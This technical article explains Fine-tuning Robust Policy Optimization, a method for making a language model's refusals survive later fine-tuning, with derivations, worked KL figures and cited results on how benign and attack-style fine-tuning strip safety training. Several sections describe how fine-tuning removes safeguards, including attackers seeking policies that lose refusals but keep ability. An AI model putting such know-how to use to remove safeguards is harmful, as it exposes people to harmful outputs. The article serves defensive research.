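# Does training a model for reward across nearby policies protect it against fine-tuning methods nobody anticipated?

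## Why later fine-tuning can undo earlier training, and what the question is

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of work. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on clinical notes, for example. Researchers have known since neural-network experiments in the 1980s that a network can lose what it learned before while it learns a new task, which they call catastrophic forgetting. A fine-tuned chat model can also stop refusing harmful requests, even though its developers trained it to refuse them.

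Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) is a training method meant to prevent that loss. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They reason that later fine-tuning will usually produce a model close to the original, so they train for a model whose near neighbours also behave well. Nobody can predict everything that people will do to a model after its release, so the method's value depends heavily on how well it works against fine-tuning that its designers did not anticipate.

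### From reference model to adapted policy

The reference model, π_ref, can follow instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse them, which gives the base policy, π. Someone later modifies π for their own purpose, producing the adapted policy, Q. In the example used from here on, a developer fine-tunes π on GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math word problems with worked answers. The developer wants better arithmetic and does not object to the refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that this fine-tuning can still remove part of a model's safety training.

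In reinforcement learning terms, a language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to every complete response y to each prompt x, written π(y|x). The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A reward r(x,y) scores a response, here between 0 and 1, for the behaviour that the developers want to keep. For a harmful prompt, a refusal earns a reward near 1 and detailed help a reward near 0.

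Developers often train refusals by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses, a scoring model that reflects human judgements rewards them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the model from wandering too far from where it began:

maximise  E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and responses, KL is a measure of distance defined below, and β sets the price of moving.

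The mathematics stage commonly uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. It adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to make each worked solution more probable. The standard SFT objective has no term for prompts outside the fine-tuning data, so it does nothing to preserve refusals, which can disappear as a side effect of changes that improve the model's mathematics. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which restricts how the model can change but can still affect its behavior outside mathematics.

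### How far a policy has moved

The usual measure of the gap between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt x it is

KL(Q ‖ π) = Σ_y Q(y|x) · ln [ Q(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when Q often produces something that π rarely did.

An example with two outcomes shows the scale of the divergence. Suppose π refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, while after the mathematics training Q refuses with probability 0.80 and complies with probability 0.20. The divergence is 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.01), or −0.17 + 0.60, about 0.43 nats. Exchanging the two policies gives about 0.18 nats, because the divergence depends on their order. If Q always complied, the divergence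 would be ln(1/0.01), about 4.6 nats.

Real responses are sequences of tokens, and over a sequence the divergence adds up. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging over responses drawn from Q then gives

KL(Q ‖ π) = Σ_t E[ KL( Q(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

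where y_<t is the response up to token t. In words, the whole-response KL is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An average of 0.1 nats per token over a response of 200 tokens comes to 20 nats.

In the FRPO results, Sabbaghi and colleagues report per-token KL, which is whole-response KL divided by length. Most of their fine-tuning runs end between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, or 4 to 60 nats for a 200-token response. Going from a 99% refusal rate to zero takes only 4.6 nats, so a KL that looks tiny per token can be large enough for a policy to stop refusing entirely.

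### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The finding that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals dates from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass over ordinary public datasets. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of everyday instructions with answers, and only Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. For Llama-2, they used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size.

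The safety test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each response against the policy from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
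| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction to the model, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after fine-tuning. The rate rose in all five cases, but by much less than under attack-style fine-tuning, which is intended to remove the safeguards. Fine-tuning on a small set of openly harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. On Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes over the data did not reliably add to it.

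Both models are long out of date, but the effect still appears in tests from 2026. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with safety-trained models that gave unsafe answers to almost none of a set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe answers rose to 85.7% in the worst case across their models and datasets. Their judge's criterion differs from the top score that Qi's team counted, so the two sets of percentages are not exactly comparable. Accuracy on a science question set fell by only about 10%. Random examples broke the refusals about as badly as those chosen for conflicting most, or least, with the safety training, which suggests that the harm did not come from a few unlucky examples.

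The proposed explanation is that the model still represents the request as one to refuse, but the last layers of the network no longer turn this into a refusal. The evidence is that retraining on a few safety examples restored the refusals, and that starting the response with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights. LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals, but it helped less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

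*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) traces the damage to the internal representations that mediate refusal, which drift and become distorted during fine-tuning. Its measurements come from training on ten harmful examples, so they are weaker evidence about the mathematics case than about attacks. The problem also occurs in audio-language models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that across three such models, jailbreak success rose from single digits to as high as 87.12% after fine-tuning on harmless recordings, which the researchers had filtered by proximity rather than drawn at random.

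### Defences during fine-tuning and defences before it

One response is to change how the later fine-tuning happens. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusal into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning. It rose to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, and to 19.7% with 500 refusal examples added. Using 1,000 examples instead did not help further (22.1%). Asif and Amiri propose RefusalGuard, which also works at this stage. It freezes the model, learns small edits to its internal states for the new task, and penalises edits that affect the part associated with refusal. They report attack success rates comparable to those of the original model.

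These measures work only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses them. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose them on its customers, or repair the model afterwards, because the weights never leave its machines. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy chooses the data, the learning rate and the algorithm, and can leave the safeguard out through malice or because they have never heard of it. In *TamperBench*, a test suite for modified models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that only defences built in during the original safety training remain relevant to open weights, because only those are copied with the model. Protecting released models therefore requires building the defence in beforehand, though this doesn't show that any particular defence works.

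FRPO belongs to this family because it changes the reinforcement learning that produces π and places no requirements on whoever makes Q. Sabbaghi and colleagues write that the base model must withstand future fine-tuning "regardless of the downstream task or algorithm", but their formal claim is narrower. It covers any fine-tuning method, provided that Q ends up within a neighbourhood of π, defined as the set of adapted policies whose average KL divergence from π is at most some radius ρ.

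### What counts as outside

The question is whether a base policy trained with FRPO keeps more of its original reward after later fine-tuning than one trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard reinforcement learning method that FRPO modifies. The two policies must behave equally well beforehand, and both must be fine-tuned by the same procedure, one that played no part in designing or tuning FRPO. Fine-tuning must continue until both have learned the new task equally well, because a model that resisted all change would also keep its refusals but would be useless to a developer who wanted better arithmetic.

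An adaptation can fall outside the family that FRPO prepares for in several ways, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

*Distance.* Fine-tuning may move the policy farther than ρ, for instance when the learning rate is high. Sabbaghi and colleagues answer that the models they tested lose their general helpfulness at around 0.3 nats per token, so a policy beyond that range would be of little use to anyone. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary fine-tuning, where someone adapts the model to a harmless task and has no wish to alter its safety behaviour. It is less reassuring for attack-style fine-tuning, where someone is searching for a policy beyond that range that has lost its refusals but kept its abilities.

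*Changes that an average can miss.* A policy can have a small reported divergence and still have lost the behaviour in question. The limit ρ applies to an average over prompts, which Sabbaghi and colleagues chose deliberately so that Q could change a great deal on the new task, but this also lets Q change a great deal on harmful prompts. If one prompt in fifty is harmful, and Q stops refusing those but responds to the rest as before, a divergence of 4.6 nats on each harmful prompt becomes an average of 0.09. Harmful requests of a kind missing from the prompt collection do not enter the average at all. Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. If the first word determines whether a response refuses, the whole 4.6 nats can fall on that one token. Over a 200-token response, that is 0.023 nats per token, close to the bottom of the range in the FRPO experiments.

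The experiments behind FRPO's safety results cover SFT on Alpaca and GSM8K, with and without LoRA and at a range of learning rates, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness. They do not include attack-style fine-tuning. A procedure they left out might still produce a policy within the neighbourhood, where the mathematics applies, or it might not. The effect of a new method and the effect of a larger KL distance therefore need separate tests. A held-out procedure, which the designers reserve for the final test, can provide evidence about the effect of a new method only if someone also measures the KL distance.

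### Measuring what remains

Sabbaghi and colleagues use two public benchmarks to measure safety after fine-tuning. One of them, HarmBench, supplies harmful requests and a standard way to test whether a model refuses them. Sabbaghi and colleagues report the refusal rate, where higher is safer. Hossain and colleagues point out that HarmBench tests attacks through the prompt, not changes to the weights, so researchers fine-tune the model first and then run the benchmark on it.

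StrongREJECT scores responses from 0 to 1, where higher is more harmful. A judge model, or a smaller model trained to reproduce its scores, bases the score on whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. This separates detailed help from an empty "yes", which a count of refusals cannot do. But a model that has lost the ability to write a competent answer also scores low. Sabbaghi and colleagues found this with a rival defence, whose harmfulness score dropped after the mathematics training because its general helpfulness had collapsed. A low StrongREJECT score is therefore a good result only if a separate measure shows that the model is still capable of other tasks.

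## How FRPO trains against a neighbourhood of policies

GRPO raises the average reward of the responses that a policy writes now. FRPO raises the lowest average reward that any policy in the neighbourhood would earn. Sabbaghi and colleagues state this as a max-min problem:

maximise over π:  min over Q { E_x E_{y∼Q}[ r(x,y) ] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where every Q must satisfy  E_x[ KL(Q(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ] ≤ ρ

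E_x is the average over prompts, and E_{y∼Q} is the average over Q's responses to one prompt. The inner minimum scores each candidate π by the reward of the worst policy in its neighbourhood. Training searches for the π with the highest score after subtracting the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The minimum covers every policy within ρ of π, including many that no real fine-tuning would produce.

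The formula has two KL terms. The β term limits how far the developers move π from π_ref during safety training, and the ρ term describes how far someone else may later move Q from π. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that a smaller β, which lets π move farther from π_ref, produced policies that kept more of their safety reward after fine-tuning. This held among settings that preserved the model's helpfulness and the variety of its output.

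ρ limits how much the model's responses change on average over the training prompts, which in the safety experiments were 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. If a developer then fine-tunes on GSM8K, the limit therefore applies only to the side effects on those 2,000 prompts, and not to the change in how the model answers arithmetic problems, unless such problems are among the 2,000.

### Solving for the worst policy

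The inner minimum has an exact solution, so Sabbaghi and colleagues don't have to train a new worst-case Q after every update to π, which would be very slow.

The derivation begins with the likelihood ratio, L(y|x) = Q(y|x) / π(y|x). A ratio of 3 means that Q writes a response three times as often as π does. Everything about Q then becomes an average over responses from π, which the developers can sample:

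E_{y∼Q}[r] = E_{y∼π}[L · r]

KL(Q ‖ π) = E_{y∼π}[L · ln L]

E_{y∼π}[L] = 1

The last line only requires that Q's probabilities add up to one.

The next step is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the quantity to be minimised and puts a price on each. The price of KL is λ, which cannot be negative, and η(x) is the price of breaking the sum-to-one rule on prompt x:

E_x E_{y∼π}[ L · r + λ · L ln L + η(x) · (L − 1) ] − λρ

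The original problem is to maximise this over the Lagrange multipliers, then minimise the result over L. Swapping the order makes the problem much easier, and here both orders give the same value, though in general they may not. They agree because strong duality holds, since L ln L is convex and the policy Q = π, whose KL is zero, lies strictly inside the limit.

With the prices fixed, the minimum over L is ordinary calculus. Setting the derivative to zero gives r + λ(ln L + 1) + η(x) = 0, so L is proportional to exp(−r/λ). The sum-to-one rule supplies the constant:

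Q*(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(−r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = E_{y∼π}[ exp(−r(x,y)/λ) ]

The worst policy in the neighbourhood, Q*, therefore produces the same responses as π in different proportions. At λ = 0.2, the probability of a response with reward 0 relative to one with reward 1 is e⁵, or about 148, times as high under Q* as under π. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Reversing the sign in the formula gives the best policy within a KL limit. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses that version to study how to pick high-reward responses from a model without retraining it.

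Putting Q* back into the Lagrangian leaves −λ ln Z(x) for each prompt, so the lowest reward in the neighbourhood equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ · E_x[ ln Z(x) ] − λρ }

All prompts share one λ because the only limit is on the average across prompts. Q* therefore moves furthest from π on prompts where the rewards for π's responses vary, and doesn't move at all on prompts where every response earns the same reward.

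In principle, each ρ has its own best λ. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead let the developer choose λ directly. The term λρ is then a constant that cannot affect training, and the objective becomes

J_λ(π) = −E_x[ λ · ln E_{y∼π}[ exp(−r(x,y)/λ) ] ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is called the entropic risk. When λ is small, the lowest-reward responses dominate it. As λ approaches infinity, it becomes the average reward, which is GRPO's objective and corresponds to a neighbourhood of radius zero.

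### An example with two policies

Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 0.8 on a prompt, while policy B earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average reward, 0.9, so GRPO's objective favours it.

At λ = 0.2, A's robust value is −0.2 · ln(e⁻⁴), which is 0.8. For B, Z is 0.9 · e⁻⁵ + 0.1, or about 0.106, so its robust value is −0.2 · ln(0.106), or about 0.45. A therefore scores higher under FRPO's objective.

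The worst-case Q for policy B gives the bad response a probability of 0.1/0.106, or about 94%. Q's average reward is only 0.06, and its KL divergence from B is about 1.96 nats. B's robust value is higher than 0.06 because it adds a penalty for that divergence, giving 0.06 + 0.2 · 1.96 = 0.45. Among policies within 1.96 nats of B, the lowest average reward is therefore 0.06. Within the same distance of A, the lowest is still 0.8, because A has no worse response whose probability could increase.

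A real language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any response, so A is an idealisation. If A earned 0 once in a thousand responses, its robust value at λ = 0.2 would fall slightly, to 0.79. B has the higher robust value when λ is above about 0.66.

### Variance and the choice of λ

When λ is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the entropic risk has a simple approximation:

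−λ · ln E[ exp(−r/λ) ] ≈ E[r] − Var(r) / (2λ)

Subtracting λρ and choosing the best λ gives

λ ≈ std(r) / √(2ρ)

robust reward ≈ E[r] − √( 2ρ · Var(r) )

Here std(r) is the standard deviation of reward among responses to the same prompt, with the variance averaged over prompts before taking the square root. FRPO thus gives up some average reward for consistency, and it penalises inconsistency more when the neighbourhood is larger.

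The approximation is accurate only when the spread of rewards, std(r), is small compared with λ. Under the rule, std(r)/λ equals √(2ρ), so ρ must be well below half a nat. For policy B at λ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.68, but the exact value is 0.45.

Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values and testing the models after fine-tuning. The best value was 0.2 for safety training and 2 for a separate experiment on mathematical ability. By the end of training, the standard deviation of the reward was about 0.05 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If ρ is the same in both, the rule predicts this tenfold difference in λ. This is a loose check, because a λ of 1 did almost as well in the mathematics experiment.

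The size of λ is harder to reconcile with the theory. For per-token KL between 0.02 and 0.3, Sabbaghi and colleagues put the best λ between 0.35 and 0.09, a range that includes 0.2. But ρ in the max-min problem limits the KL of the whole response, which is 200 times larger for a 200-token response. The rule then divides λ by √200, or about 14, so the best λ is roughly between 0.025 and 0.006.

Conversely, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a λ of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.03 nats per response. If all the variation came from rare responses that earn 0 while the rest earn 1, the exact formula would give about 1 nat. Both figures are well below the 4 to 60 nats that most of the fine-tuning runs would reach over a 200-token response. FRPO at λ = 0.2 may still protect a model at those distances, but only experiments can establish that, because the derivation covers a smaller neighbourhood.

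### Training on small groups of responses

The training loop is nearly the same as GRPO's. For each prompt, a recent copy of the policy generates a group of G responses (G = 8 in the safety experiments), and a reward model scores them. Both methods then subtract the group's average reward from each reward to get the advantage, A_i. FRPO averages exp(−A_i/λ) over the group to estimate Z(x), then adjusts the policy's weights to increase −λ log Z(x). Using advantages instead of rewards doesn't change the update, because the group average cancels.

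The estimate also includes the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy of the policy that generated it. FRPO caps these ratios, as GRPO does, so that one batch cannot change the policy too much. FRPO needs no additional responses and no second model, so Sabbaghi and colleagues say it uses no more computation than GRPO.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses from policy B, one fails and seven succeed. Each response's share of the group's total weight is proportional to exp(−A_i/λ). At λ = 0.2, the failure receives 0.955 and each success 0.006. The update lowers the probability of every response, including the successes, in proportion to its share.

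In theory this does no harm, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on all possible responses cancels out on average. With eight samples it does not cancel, and the leftover noise can outweigh the signal. FRPO therefore includes a baseline, a term that adds the same positive amount to every response's coefficient. In the example the baseline is 1/8, which changes the failure's coefficient to −0.83 and each success's to +0.12. When Sabbaghi and colleagues removed the baseline, training collapsed. The model began to choose tokens at random, its responses turned into gibberish and its helpfulness reward fell.

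The table uses the same arithmetic to show where FRPO and GRPO concentrate their training. It gives the total downward push on failing responses in a group of eight, up to a constant factor, when successes earn 1 and failures earn 0.

| Failures in the group | GRPO | FRPO, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

FRPO makes its largest updates on prompts where the policy nearly always succeeds but occasionally fails, whereas GRPO makes its largest updates where the policy fails about half the time. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that this also helped on harmless prompts, where their FRPO models earned higher rewards during training. An unnecessary refusal earns close to zero reward, so one refusal alongside seven helpful answers produces a strong correction.

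Their code follows the formula except that it omits the λ in front of the logarithm, because otherwise the size of each update would depend on λ. This changes the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model relative to the reward, so they retuned β to keep the policy's distance from π_ref within bounds.

### The jackknife correction

Small groups also bias the estimate, because the logarithm of an average over eight responses does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true average. Policy B fails on one response in ten, so 43% of its groups of eight contain no failures, and in those groups it looks perfect. Over all possible groups, the average estimate of B's robust value at λ = 0.2 is 0.63, compared with a true value of 0.45.

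Small groups also make the worst case milder than the formula specifies. If the weights come from groups of eight, the bad response gets a probability of about 55% on average instead of 94%, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.62 nats instead of 1.96. Phan and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting never produces a distribution farther from the original than the intended one, and that with N samples the KL divergence is at most ln N. For eight samples, that limit is 2.08 nats, however small λ is.

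The jackknife is a statistical correction for errors that shrink as a sample grows. FRPO recalculates the estimate G times, leaving out a different response each time, and combines the results:

ln Z̃ = G · ln Ẑ − ((G − 1)/G) · Σ_j ln Ẑ_{−j}

Here Ẑ is the estimate from the whole group and Ẑ_{−j} is the estimate without response j. Estimates from seven responses are slightly more biased than the estimate from eight, and the difference can be used to estimate the main part of the bias. Subtracting that part reduces the bias from order 1/G to order 1/G². For policy B, the correction lowers the average estimate from 0.63 to 0.49. It does not help with the 43% of groups without a failure, because their rewards are all equal and they produce no update.

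Sabbaghi and colleagues trained one model with the correction and one without it. The two models had similar safety rewards throughout training, but after later fine-tuning, the uncorrected model's reward dropped more sharply and its StrongREJECT score rose more. A developer who watched only the training curves could not have told which model was more fragile. The result also supports the proposed mechanism, because the models differed only in how accurately training estimated the robust objective, and the model trained with the more accurate estimate was more robust.

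### Methods that vary the data

FRPO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the solution that does best under the least favourable distribution in some set. In FRPO, that set contains policies. Several other methods for training language models are also called distributionally robust, but they use sets of data distributions. Most of them modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where people have marked one as better.

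*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) takes the worst case over prompt distributions. It measures their distance from the training distribution by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Its experiments train on one dataset, Unified-Feedback, and test on two others. The paper reports that robust training made the reward models more accurate on average, and markedly so on some tasks, such as reasoning. Nobody fine-tunes the model again between training and testing, so the results are evidence about unfamiliar prompts but don't show what happens when someone changes the weights.

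*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies the preference data. One of its two methods uses a KL limit and is mathematically close to FRPO, since the worst case again gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly. But those examples are human comparisons in a fixed dataset, whereas FRPO reweights responses the model has just written. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the prompts and responses fixed and varies only the judgement about which response is better. The argument for this choice is that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but will probably not settle what people prefer.

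The most recent of these methods, *TPO* (2026), allows for shifts between groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the preferences for a given prompt. The paper describes it as the first robust objective to cover all three together. It does not cover later changes to the policy.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, states that "the ambiguity set, not only its radius, defines the protected shift." If a method guards against changes in the prompts, increasing its radius does not make it guard against fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks low loss across nearby weights, uses another set again, because two models with similar weights can behave quite differently.

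FRPO takes a minimum over policies but an ordinary average over a fixed collection of prompts, so no choice of ρ accounts for a change in the prompts.

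## What the mathematics promises outside the neighbourhood

FRPO's guarantee covers any policy within ρ of π, regardless of the fine-tuning method that produced it. Suppose one developer fine-tunes π on GSM8K with LoRA and a small learning rate, while another updates all the weights on a different dataset and happens to reach the same response probabilities. Both end up with the same policy Q, so the guarantee is the same.

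This is the best theoretical reason to expect FRPO's protection to transfer. Defences that simulate fine-tuning during training, such as TAR, have no equivalent theoretical support. TAR, which Sabbaghi and colleagues use as a comparison, repeatedly fine-tunes the model adversarially to find its weak points. Only experiments can show whether the resulting protection extends to procedures that weren't simulated.

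FRPO's guarantee applies only if the fine-tuned model ends inside the neighbourhood of π. A developer can measure how far the model has moved from π once it exists, but nobody can tell beforehand whether a new procedure will end inside the neighbourhood. What the mathematics implies at larger distances therefore matters too.

### A floor that falls with distance

Some guarantee remains beyond the radius. Sabbaghi and colleagues give no bound for larger distances, but one follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result about replacing one probability distribution with another. The bound and worked figures below are calculated from that inequality and FRPO's published settings, and are not results from the FRPO paper.

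*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial on guarantees for learned models, traces the inequality to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. For any function f of the response,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q ‖ π) + ln E_π[e^f]

*PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. With L = Q/π as before, the KL divergence is the average of ln L under Q, so

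E_Q[f] − KL(Q ‖ π) = E_Q[ ln(e^f / L) ] ≤ ln E_Q[ e^f / L ] = ln E_π[e^f]

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. In the last step, dividing by L turns an average over Q back into an average over π.

Now let f be −r/λ and multiply both sides by −λ, which reverses the inequality:

E_Q[r] ≥ −λ · ln E_π[ exp(−r/λ) ] − λ · KL(Q ‖ π)

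The first term on the right is the entropic risk that FRPO maximises, written V from here on. The inequality holds on each prompt, so it also holds for averages over prompts. It applies to every adapted policy, however far away, and to every positive λ, including values not used in training.

For a fixed λ, the right-hand side is a straight line that starts at V when Q equals π and falls by λ for each nat Q moves away from π. Policy B from the earlier example, which earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, has a V of 0.75 at λ = 0.5. The worst policy within 0.41 nats of B earns 0.55. If fine-tuning goes another 0.4 nats, the floor drops by 0.2, to 0.35. A small overshoot therefore lowers the floor only a little, which is also good for transfer.

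The reward exceeds the floor by an amount that has an exact formula:

E_Q[r] = V − λ · KL(Q ‖ π) + λ · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

The worst-case policy from the dual derivation, Q*, reweights π's responses by exp(−r/λ). *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) uses the same kind of reweighted distribution to prove the full Donsker–Varadhan formula. The reward equals the floor only if fine-tuning produces Q*. The further the fine-tuned policy Q is from Q*, the more its reward exceeds the floor.

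### Fixing the target instead of the radius

Some operations researchers have made a bound of this kind the goal of the optimisation. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, consider a firm that must plan from past data when the future distribution will differ from the past by an unknown amount. Robust optimisation would have the firm choose a radius and minimise the worst expected cost inside it. Long and colleagues instead have the firm name a cost it can accept, τ, and look for the decision with the smallest k such that

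E_P[cost] − τ ≤ k · Δ(P, P̂)   for every distribution P

P̂ is the distribution of the past data and Δ is a measure of distance. The smallest k measures how fragile the decision is.

Robust optimisation guarantees that the cost won't exceed its worst-case value inside the radius, but sets no limit outside it. Robust satisficing limits the excess at every distance, though it allows some even at short distances. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a stocking problem in which emergency supplies cost twice as much as ordinary ones. If total demand is limited but could fall on any one of many locations, the worst case is always demand at a location where the firm has no stock. For a wide range of radii, the robust solution is therefore to order nothing and pay the emergency price, while the satisficing solution spreads some stock across the locations.

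*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that the satisficing solutions dominated the robust ones in Long and colleagues' numerical studies of investment portfolios and stock levels. This gives some support to aiming at a bound on all distributions, though none of these studies involves fine-tuning a language model.

In FRPO's terms, fragility at a target reward τ is the smallest λ for which V is at least τ. For a target of 0.8, policy A, which always earns 0.8, has a fragility of zero, and policy B's is about 0.66. Satisficing would fix the starting height of the line and make the slope as gentle as possible, whereas FRPO fixes the slope and raises the starting height. Once the developers have chosen λ, ρ no longer affects FRPO's training, so in practice FRPO is closer to satisficing than it appears when described in terms of a neighbourhood.

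Both approaches limit an average, which is weak protection if one harmful answer could do serious damage. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also starts with a target, but it limits the violation in the outcome that occurs, and the limit depends on how far that outcome is from the prediction. FRPO's bound gives no such limit for a single response.

### Where the floor reaches zero

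V cannot exceed 1, the highest possible reward. At λ = 0.2 the floor is therefore at most 1 − 0.2 · KL, which reaches zero at 5 nats per response. Rewards cannot be negative, so the bound gives no information beyond 5 nats.

The same limit also follows from the work of Phan and colleagues, who note that reweighting a policy by exp(βr) moves it by no more than β times the highest reward. The same holds for reweighting towards low rewards, with 1/λ in place of β. So at λ = 0.2, the worst-case policy in FRPO's objective is never more than 5 nats from π.

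Five nats is also the more generous figure, because it assumes that reward and KL are measured on harmful prompts alone. Half of FRPO's safety-training prompts are harmless, and the average reward covers both halves. A policy that answers every harmless request perfectly but refuses no harmful ones still averages 0.5. To guarantee any refusals, the floor on the combined average must be above 0.5, which requires a combined KL below 2.5 nats.

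Over a 200-token response, most of the FRPO fine-tuning runs would fall between 4 and 60 nats. The guaranteed floor is at most 0.2 at 4 nats, and there is no floor for nearly all of the range.

A smaller λ makes the line less steep, so the limit might seem to come only from the choice of λ. But a policy's own rare responses also set a limit. Suppose π complies with a certain harmful request once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. The divergence needed to bring compliance up to one half is

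0.5 · ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 3.9 nats

and full compliance takes ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and adds V at λ = 0.2, with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying.

| Compliance before fine-tuning | Nats to half compliance | Nats to full compliance | V at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
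| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 0.997 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 0.99997 |

Making compliance a hundred times rarer adds 4.6 nats to the distance at which it could become certain. This makes the model more robust, but 4.6 nats is small compared with the distances that fine-tuning covers. To rule out full compliance everywhere within 60 nats, the initial probability of compliance would have to be below about 1 in 10²⁶.

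The last column also shows that FRPO provides little incentive to keep reducing compliance once it is rare. For the policy that complies once in 10,000 attempts, the worst-case policy at λ = 0.2 is 0.06 nats away and complies 1.5% of the time. V is already 0.997 out of a possible 1, although another policy 3.9 nats away complies half the time.

A different λ gives a better bound for the same policy. For a target of 0.9, the policy's fragility is about 0.10, so its guaranteed reward at 5 nats is about 0.38, whereas the λ = 0.2 bound guarantees no reward there. The 5-nat limit therefore comes from the training objective, and a policy trained with it can have a somewhat better guarantee. But no choice of λ helps beyond 9.2 nats, because a policy that always complies exists at that distance.

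### Nats per token and nats per response

These distances are per response, as the theorem requires. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead used per-token KL to predict the best λ. The prediction matched their preferred value of 0.2, so they conclude that developers could choose λ without trying different values.

With whole-response KL, the same rule gives the much smaller λ calculated earlier, 0.025 or less for 200 tokens. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5, all larger than this. Robustness got worse below the best value they found, which suggests that going lower would not have helped. But they point out that a small λ makes estimates from small groups more biased, so the decline could come from having only eight responses per prompt. In that case, it would not count against the rule.

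The per-token figures may be defensible because the training algorithm also averages over tokens, both in each response's contribution and in the penalty for leaving π_ref. The implemented objective is therefore not exactly the one in the theorem, and a per-token distance may describe it better.

However, the averaging does not change how much extra weight FRPO gives low-reward responses, which λ controls. If λ = 0.2 were the penalty for one nat of divergence per token, the penalty for one nat over a whole 200-token response would be 0.2/200, or 0.001. The worst-case policy would then weight responses by exp(−r/0.001), so a response with a reward of 0.99 would count about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 1. In FRPO it counts about 1.05 times as much, because the weights are those of a whole-response neighbourhood at λ = 0.2.

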